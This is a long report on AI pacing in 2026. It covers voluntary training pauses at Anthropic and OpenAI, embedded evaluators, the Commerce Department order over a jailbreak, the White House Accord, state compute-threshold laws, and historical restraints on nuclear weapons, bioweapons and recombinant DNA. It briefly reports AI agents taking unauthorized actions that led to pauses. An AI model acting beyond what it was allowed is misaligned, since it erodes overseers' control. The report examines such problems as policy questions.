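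Anthropic's largest step was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment. No incident had forced the delay, which Amodei disclosed on November 30. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

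Anthropic also adopted its 14-day waiting period for each model that "advances the frontier". Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes Amodei's argument that even two weeks helps because it prevents the tightest form of the loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next one. Reece, a software developer, agrees that this would limit the recursive part of the process. It would also give researchers some time alone with the new model. But Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, and it describes the rule as an experiment.

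| Company and start | What stopped | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Some training | Two weeks, longer for the largest reinforcement learning runs | Attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, summer | Riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks, longer in some cases | Unauthorized actions by agents |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Until October 1 | Unauthorized actions by agents |
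| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | A newer version came out in mid-November | The model fell short of safety standards |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |
| Anthropic, November | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | 14 days per model | Slowing the feedback loop |

Embedded evaluators have also started work at Anthropic, and the White House has urged similar steps across the industry. At OpenAI, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems in October, according to KSL. That is a useful early result, though security holes are an easy case for evaluators because the company wants them found. Evaluators would face a harder case if they thought a profitable training run should stop.

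### Two proposals for going further

Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is mainly a proposal for legislation. Its five principles are risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei says the government should be able to block internal training and use as well as commercial releases. The speed limit is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Pacing the frontier would tie further gains in capability to matching gains in safety and security.

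Even so, Amodei regards stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI's benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely, but that decision would rest only on Anthropic's own judgment of the evidence.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, while calling it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Reece points out that Amodei is more worried about how fast AI advances, while OpenAI's leaders are more worried about how far it gets ahead of people. Unlike a limit on speed, a limit on capability requires developers to stop once a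 system reaches it, unless they can show that their safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the shared measure of a model's level. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. Perplexity is easy to measure, but it mostly tracks pretraining, so a developer could use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at research while barely changing its score.

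OpenAI also left out the parts that would make the proposal binding. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The industry had been discussing such questions for at least a month. Altman presented three pacing proposals to employees in October, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would soon learn how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

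### Did progress slow?

Companies kept releasing new models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released the same month.

Releases alone don't show whether the companies slowed down, since the same models might have come out earlier without the pauses. OpenAI says its September halt came "at a real competitive cost", and there is no reason to doubt that it lost some time. But METR estimated that same autumn that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. If pauses reduced a company's progress by a tenth while AI assistance doubled its speed, it would still be moving 1.8 times as fast as before. The companies have probably progressed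 more slowly than they could have, but no more slowly than a year earlier.

Anthropic's pretraining delay began too late to affect the November models, and it may matter less than its length suggests. Lifland modeled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. A LessWrong commenter called Archimedes wondered whether it was really a pause, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and have other uses for the chips. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement.

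### What pushes companies to keep going

Companies most often cite competition as their reason for not slowing down more. If rivals are a few months behind, a company that stops for a few months loses its lead. Its customers can switch to another model in an afternoon, taking away revenue that would have paid for chips. This pressure explains why the pauses so far have lasted weeks and why the companies that paused want rules that bind everyone.

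The stock market adds to the pressure not to slow down. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, less than two weeks before Amodei's second essay. The company gave public shareholders almost no control, as Fortune explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026), so they cannot vote to make it go faster. But they can sell their shares, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and reduces the value of employees' shares. Altman announced in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, and could do that work better as a private company. This was one of the clearest cases that autumn of an AI company giving up money for a stated safety reason, although it delayed a share sale and not a training run.

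Antitrust law is also an obstacle to companies slowing down together. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, such as agreements to produce less. A court could see an agreement among AI companies to train weaker models, or to release them later, in much the same way, whatever the companies' motive.

On September 18, six days after the endorsements of Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI company is now called. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Plaintiffs in such cases normally have to show an actual agreement, and similar public statements are not enough by themselves. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason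 to discourage private talks about the pace of development.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before working on safety. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would show companies which discussions the government regards as legally safe, but it would not stop private plaintiffs like the chatbot subscribers from suing.

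The law allows a company to delay its own training for as long as it likes. It also allows companies to jointly ask the government for a rule that binds all of them, as their employees did in July. Antitrust law therefore helps explain why the industry has no joint speed limit, but it cannot explain why Anthropic's delay is six weeks instead of six months.

### The critics and the replies

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, made this point as a challenge to OpenAI and Anthropic on the day the first essay came out. If they did not pace themselves voluntarily, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape regulation for their own benefit. The companies have since done some of what he asked, though most of OpenAI's steps followed incidents that would have embarrassed it into acting anyway.

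Dave Karpf, who studies the public writing of technology executives, thinks Amodei is sincere. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he argues that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei's worry was not strong enough to delay the company's share offering. Karpf mainly objects to trusting the industry to regulate itself. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

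Karpf expects evaluators without such backing to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn a fifth of that for similar work alongside its staff will eventually apply for a job there. If the AI industry's own funders pay evaluators comparable salaries, the evaluators are no longer independent. Karpf also cites the writer SE Gyges, who objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

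This is a strong objection to voluntary evaluators, and Amodei's proposals partly answer it. In his September essay, he already asked governments to require evaluators at other companies, and in November he proposed making them a legal duty for every frontier developer. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability. A company seeking regulation for its own convenience would more likely ask for the opposite on both points. The waiting period would also most restrict whichever company has the best model, which in November was Anthropic. These measures do not settle who pays the evaluators.

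The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organized a blunter statement, dated November 18. It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" on the grounds that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also point to the promise Anthropic dropped in February. Their newsletter *AISN #86* (2026) reported more than 1,000 signatures by November 24. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster.

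Amodei argues in Anthropic's defense that it starts a "race to the top", in which its safety practices attract talented people and other companies copy them to compete. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. Amodei admits that being in the lead makes this approach more effective but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, thinks that is a bad trade because Anthropic's example draws rivals into two races, one toward better safety practices and one toward superintelligence, and even the best current practices are far from adequate for what the second race would produce. Since Amodei also says the approach works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, Anthropic could give up its lead and keep part of the benefit.

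## Have governments limited how capable AI may become?

By December 2026, none of the main AI measures in the United States or the European Union limited how capable AI systems could become. They mostly dealt with the release and use of frontier models, or required developers to report on the risks. A government limit could cover every developer in its territory and last longer than a voluntary pause, which a company can end whenever it wants.

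| Measure | What it restricts or requires | Legally binding? | Does it limit capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department order, June 2026 | Use of two Anthropic models by foreign nationals | Yes, for 18 days | Not directly |
| US vetting plan, August 2026 | Government preview of up to 30 days before release | No | No |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | No | No |
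| National Security Agency request, reported December 2026 | Cryptography research at two companies | Apparently not | One capability only |
| California's SB 53 | Safety plans and incident reports | Yes | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety plans and incident reports | From January 2027 | No |
| EU AI Act | Risk assessment, safeguards and incident reports | Yes | No, but regulators can restrict sales |

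### The order that shut off two models

The most forceful of these measures took effect within hours. On the evening of Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Fortune (2026) reported. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

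The department's letter gave no specific reason. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

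The department lifted the controls on June 30. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Also in June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

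The Commerce order restricted the use of Anthropic's best models, but the company could still train a successor. The order may have slowed Anthropic's research a little, because foreign staff lost access to those models for almost three weeks, though American staff could still use them.

The episode is still important evidence on whether governments can regulate frontier developers. Officials knew whom to write to, and the company complied the same day without any new law. But export controls would be a poor tool for limiting capability in general, because they are meant to keep technology from foreigners. They give the government no obvious way to stop an American company from training a stronger model with American staff.

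### A review that companies may decline

Ten days before the Commerce order, Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order requires agencies to design a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

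The order also states that this part of it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump was due to sign a stronger draft on May 21 but rejected it hours before, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns.

NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order matters more than its voluntary terms suggest, because it creates a government test of when a model has become dangerous. An agency that approved AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines would need such a test, though the order rules out such an agency. This is a fair point about cyberattacks, but the test covers only cyber capabilities. A government that wanted to limit recursive self-improvement would also need to measure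 how good a model is at AI research.

Officials finished the review framework by its August deadline but would not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. They exempted open-weight models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The framework therefore does not cover the models that are hardest to control after release. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, dated September 9, 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups urged Trump to publish the framework. It was still secret the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

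Companies may find it hard to refuse a voluntary review from a government that has just shut off a competitor's models. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, called the arrangement a system of soft compliance. She said a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides its model threatens national security, as the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. Before the August meeting where officials showed companies the framework, five Democratic senators had complained about the administration's changing instructions and wanted Congress to replace them with clear public rules.

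Even if this review were mandatory, it would do little to slow capability gains, because the developer could keep using the model internally during the 30 days. Amodei's proposed waiting period would restrict that internal use.

### Trump's answer to the calls for a slowdown

On September 13, the day after Amodei called for pacing the frontier, reporters asked Trump about it. He said that the warnings were exaggerated and that "negative forces" were raising them. He also said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI, wins". He allowed, however, that "we can put guardrails". Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, used the same argument about China to oppose a moratorium, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

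Trump's two reasons are independent. If the warnings are exaggerated, there is little reason to slow down even if China does the same. The argument about winning assumes that AI is very powerful, and it applies only to limits that would make the United States lose its lead. It does not apply to a slowdown that China joined, or to one shorter than the American lead, which Amodei had proposed for American companies if China did not take part.

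Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, instead told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models scared them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that their motives were not purely altruistic, because they could face huge product liability claims if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack.

Sacks's point about liability suggests that the law already gives companies a reason for caution, but a lawsuit can deter a company only up to the value of what it could lose. A company worth $1 trillion has the same amount to lose from an accident that does $1 trillion of damage as from one that does $10 trillion. Liability also does nothing to stop a less careful rival from catching up while a cautious company slows down.

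### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI). Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, is its president rather than its chief executive, so some reports, such as *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), mention five chief executives.

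Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls to monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and companies must also ensure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
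2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that problems get fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees this work, receives reports from the teams and auditors, and ensures that problems get fixed.

The first layer goes further than a review before release because it also covers training. But a company could comply with all four layers and still build the most capable system it can, as quickly as it can. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. They could discuss limits at these meetings, but they did not agree to discuss the pace of development.

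Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signers say it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. Public promises can still have some legal force, since a company that advertises audits it never carries out might face a claim for deceiving its customers. Even perfect enforcement would produce more audits, but it would slow progress only if the auditors' findings led a company to stop.

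Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### Compute thresholds in California, New York and Europe

Two U.S. states and the European Union have adopted binding rules for frontier developers. All three sets of rules use training compute as a criterion for which developers are covered, so they can be mistaken for limits on training.

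California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, a kind of risk few other laws address. All covered developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

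New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses similar thresholds but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU AI Act has a lower threshold: it presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict a model's sale in Europe or withdraw the model. But the act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, which is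 when a developer would use the model to build its successor.

Under all three laws, a developer can train a model above the threshold, for example with 10^27 FLOP, if it fulfills certain duties. By contrast, no developer would be allowed to exceed Aguirre's proposed hard limit.

Two earlier state bills would have gone further. California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and signed the milder SB 53 a year later. New York's legislature passed a similar ban on unsafe releases as part of the RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it. Counting Trump's discarded draft order, a governor or president has turned down a stronger measure and later accepted a weaker one three times in about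 two years.

SB 27 would go further than all of these. Its cap on research computing power would directly limit the growth of AI capability, but SB 27 is only a bill.

### The attempt to override the states

The strictest American rules come from states, so a federal law that overrides them, which lawyers call preemption, could remove most of the binding rules at once. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In November, congressional Republicans tried to add a preemption provision to the annual defense bill (LawAI, *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, 2025), but that attempt also failed.

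In December 2025, Trump ordered agencies to identify state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, challenge them in court and attach conditions to some federal grants. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the effect depends on how courts rule and how much states want the money. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms. It also reports that a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would create federal rules for AI and temporarily preempt some state laws.

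Federal preemption of state AI laws could help or hinder efforts to limit AI. A strong federal law would cover developers in all 50 states, so they couldn't avoid it by moving from one to another. A weak one would block bills like SB 27 and put nothing in place of the state laws. Anthropic opposes preemption unless the federal law is about as strong as the state laws it replaces, while OpenAI wants a single national standard.

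### A request to stop one kind of research

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects online banking and private messages. Any further work was to go to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency, according to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. The NSA had reportedly made the request weeks earlier. It later disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI, as Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

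In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had told the government first. They withheld their methods, restricted access to the findings and said they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

If the request was as reported, it is the closest the US government has come to limiting what AI systems can do. But it covered only one field at two companies, and both had their own reasons not to help criminals break into banks. No public law appears to have required them to comply. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compares the effort to a secret regulatory regime. Secrecy may be necessary when publishing the details would help attackers, but it also keeps the public from learning whether the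 limit exists or works.

Another problem with narrow limits like this one is that AI capabilities are hard to separate. The companies could stop assigning models to break ciphers, but a model that gets better at mathematics in general will probably get better at code-breaking too. Restricting the research would delay particular discoveries, but the underlying ability would keep growing.

### Voters, data centers and the midterms

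Americans already favored slower AI development before the incidents of summer 2026. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, and 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute published that October, 64 percent said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. The Gallup result deserves more weight because Gallup asked respondents to weigh rules against slower development, and because the institute campaigns against building superhuman AI.

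*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Trump's hands-off policy as at odds with most of the country. But polls showing that most people disagree with a policy don't show how many would change their vote over AI, and a politician can safely ignore an opinion that 80 percent of voters hold if they hold it weakly.

People have fought data centers much harder than they have fought AI models. Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, counted $64 billion in American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Residents mostly object to the noise and the demand for water and electricity, which would bother them whatever the data centers were used for. Their opposition could still slow AI by making computing power scarcer and more expensive. A developer refused by one town can build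 elsewhere, but refusals across many states would be harder to avoid.

Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026. According to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), investors worried the result would slow data center construction. The new Congress meets in January 2027. A majority in either chamber can block a preemption bill, and committee chairs can summon company executives and demand documents such as the secret vetting framework.

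Passing a limit on capability would be much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump, who will be president until January 2029, could veto a limit. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so a limit would need either many Republican votes or Trump's support. The most likely route is to attach it to a bill that Trump badly wants, such as the defense budget.

### Concern came first

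Political concern was predicted to grow as AI neared human level, and it has. A president who took office promising deregulation has shut off two commercial models and gathered the heads of the industry to sign a safety accord. But governments have so far not set the binding limits on capability that were predicted to follow.

The usual argument for that prediction assumes that governments will want to limit AI and will be able to. The Commerce order is evidence that they are able to, at least for the few companies at the frontier. There is less evidence that they will want to. American officials acted quickly when they saw a specific danger to computer security or national secrets, but Trump and Johnson rejected a general slowdown because of China. Even the senators who criticized the administration wanted clearer rules more than slower progress.

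It may be too early for such limits. AI had not reached human level by December 2026, and a frightening enough incident could change Trump's mind, in which case he could use export controls again without a new law. But broad laws take a long time. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine frontier developers under it until more than five years later. If AI can automate AI research in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, a limit on capability that legislators have not yet started drafting will probably come too late.

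## Which restraints on other technologies held, and which gave way?

As of December 2026, no major government had limited how capable AI may become, so evidence on how long such limits last has to come from other technologies. The seven cases below range from a treaty with 190 members to a seven-month pause that eleven biologists requested in a letter. They differ in what they forbade, whom they bound and whether anyone checked compliance. It also matters whether a restraint prevented something or only delayed it, and whether people would have done it without the restraint.

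### Nuclear weapons

When a reporter asked about a ban on nuclear tests in 1963, President Kennedy made the best-known forecast of the nuclear age. He said he feared there would be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and "15 or 20" by 1975 (Kennedy, *The President's News Conference*, 1963). In 1975 there were six, plus India, which had tested a device the year before but had no arsenal.

Others were as pessimistic as Kennedy. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, reviewed six decades of nuclear forecasts and found them far more pessimistic than events justified. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defense minister, wrote that "no country has resisted the temptation to make its own atomic weapons" once it was able to. By one estimate, Canada had been able to since 1957 but had not. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, named eight countries that might get the bomb within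 a decade. China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually did, but Australia, Japan, Sweden and West Germany did not. In 1966 the British writer Leonard Beaton thought there could be 32 nuclear states by 1995, but there were about eight.

Yusuf argues that early forecasts were wrong partly because forecasters looked at which countries could build a bomb and neglected which ones wanted to. Pelopidas (2011) argues that American experts and policymakers saw both the past and the future in terms of spreading nuclear weapons, which narrowed the policies they could imagine.

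The main limit on that spread is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in March 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The five states that tested a bomb before 1967 may keep their weapons, but promise to negotiate toward disarmament and not to pass the weapons on. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that the members without weapons do not divert nuclear material from civilian uses.

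The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak at first. An article republished by Bunk, a history website, compares the early treaty to "a white picket fence". The treaty lacked effective verification and was due to last only 25 years, and states including France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa stayed out. France and China joined in 1992, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

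A few members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty cheated. Iraq ran a secret weapons program in the 1980s, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so they didn't violate the treaty by building bombs. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them, and then joined in 1991.

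According to Bleek, in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, about 31 countries have at least explored a nuclear weapons program. About 14 of them went no further, and 10 of the 17 that launched a program acquired deliverable weapons. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, count nine nuclear-armed states today, with an estimated 12,187 warheads. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not cap the arsenals of the states that already had the bomb, and the world total climbed to about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s before it fell.

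The treaty doesn't deserve all the credit for the gap between Kennedy's numbers and the actual ones, because forecasts that ignored motives would probably have been too high even without it. In the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Seminar* (2016), the researcher Mariana Budjeryn asks whether the treaty is "merely an outcome of nonproliferation decisions taken for other reasons". In *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (2020), Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues give it part of the credit, along with American promises to defend allies and harsh penalties for states caught seeking nuclear weapons, but they warn that these barriers were eroding. In 2026 the German broadcaster DW reported that researchers saw more governments turning back to nuclear weapons for their defense.

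Still, 56 years into the treaty, most of the countries that could build a bomb have not built one. Japan and Germany, for example, have the scientists and the industry, and could probably have a weapon within a few years of deciding to make one.

### Biological weapons

The United States announced in November 1969 that it was ending its offensive biological weapons program, and then destroyed its stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972 and in force since March 1975, bans the development, production, stockpiling and transfer of biological weapons. A British draft would also have banned research and allowed on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). A member that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union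 had a veto.

At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons program. The program eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. Some plants were kept in reserve and together could have begun producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. Soviet scientists used the new methods of molecular genetics to look for germs that could defeat vaccines and antibiotics. By 1990 they had tested 13 agents for use as weapons, although the stockpile still held only unmodified strains.

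In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief there, admitted the real cause in 1992 as president of Russia, according to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*.

Western governments learned how large the program was from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its main institutes, defected in October 1989, and Ken Alibek, a more senior manager, followed in 1992, according to a presentation by CISSM (2013), a security research center at the University of Maryland. Even these insiders could not explain everything because, as National Defense University researchers point out, managers in the civilian part of the program lacked the clearance to know how the leadership made its decisions.

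Exposure did not stop the Soviet biological weapons program. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government about it as many as fifteen times. Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about the program, repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it and promised to abolish it, but he left the officials who ran it in their jobs. In September 1992 Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to visitors. Talks on arranging the visits failed in 1996, and the three main laboratories were still closed in 2014. But American and European aid converted many of the civilian facilities to ordinary research and commerce, and gave outsiders access to them. Russia says it has no biological weapons, but Western officials still doubt this, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*.

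The United States may have made matters worse. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons research, and after 1969 a double agent passed on the claim that the United States had secretly kept its biological weapons program. The deception ended in 1971. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that it had not affected their decision. But the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarizes a book he wrote with Raymond Zilinskas, notes that the campaign may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating. The convention did not provide for inspections, so Soviet leaders had no good way to find out that this belief was wrong.

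Canada, France and Britain had shut down their biological weapons programs in the 1950s, according to NTI, and the United States gave up its own more than two years before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed. Their compliance is therefore weak evidence that the convention could restrain a government that wanted the weapons. It failed to restrain the Soviet government, which did want them.

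### Recombinant DNA

One month before the convention came into force, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, to agree on limits to their own research. They were mainly worried about accidents rather than weapons, but *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) commemorates the two events together.

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different sources, often different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, combined genes from bacteria with DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumors. A colleague, Robert Pollack, feared that tumor genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg put off further work because he couldn't be certain it was safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.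 At a 1973 meeting, however, Francis Black of Yale argued that precautions would slow the fight against cancer and that "it behooves us to accept some risk", as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses into DNA that could multiply inside bacteria. The letter had no legal force, and nobody inspected laboratories. Even so, Berg (2004) wrote in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that "the moratorium was universally observed". It lasted about seven months, until scientists meeting at Asilomar in February 1975 decided to resume the work under strict safety rules.

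In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines that assigned each kind of experiment a level of physical containment. The levels ranged from P1, which meant standard laboratory practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH prohibited some work, including the deliberate release of altered organisms into the environment.

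The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research at first bound only researchers with NIH support (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). Other federal agencies soon required the researchers they funded to comply, and most companies complied voluntarily. The penalty for breaking the rules was loss of funding. In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced a dozen bills to regulate the research, but none passed.

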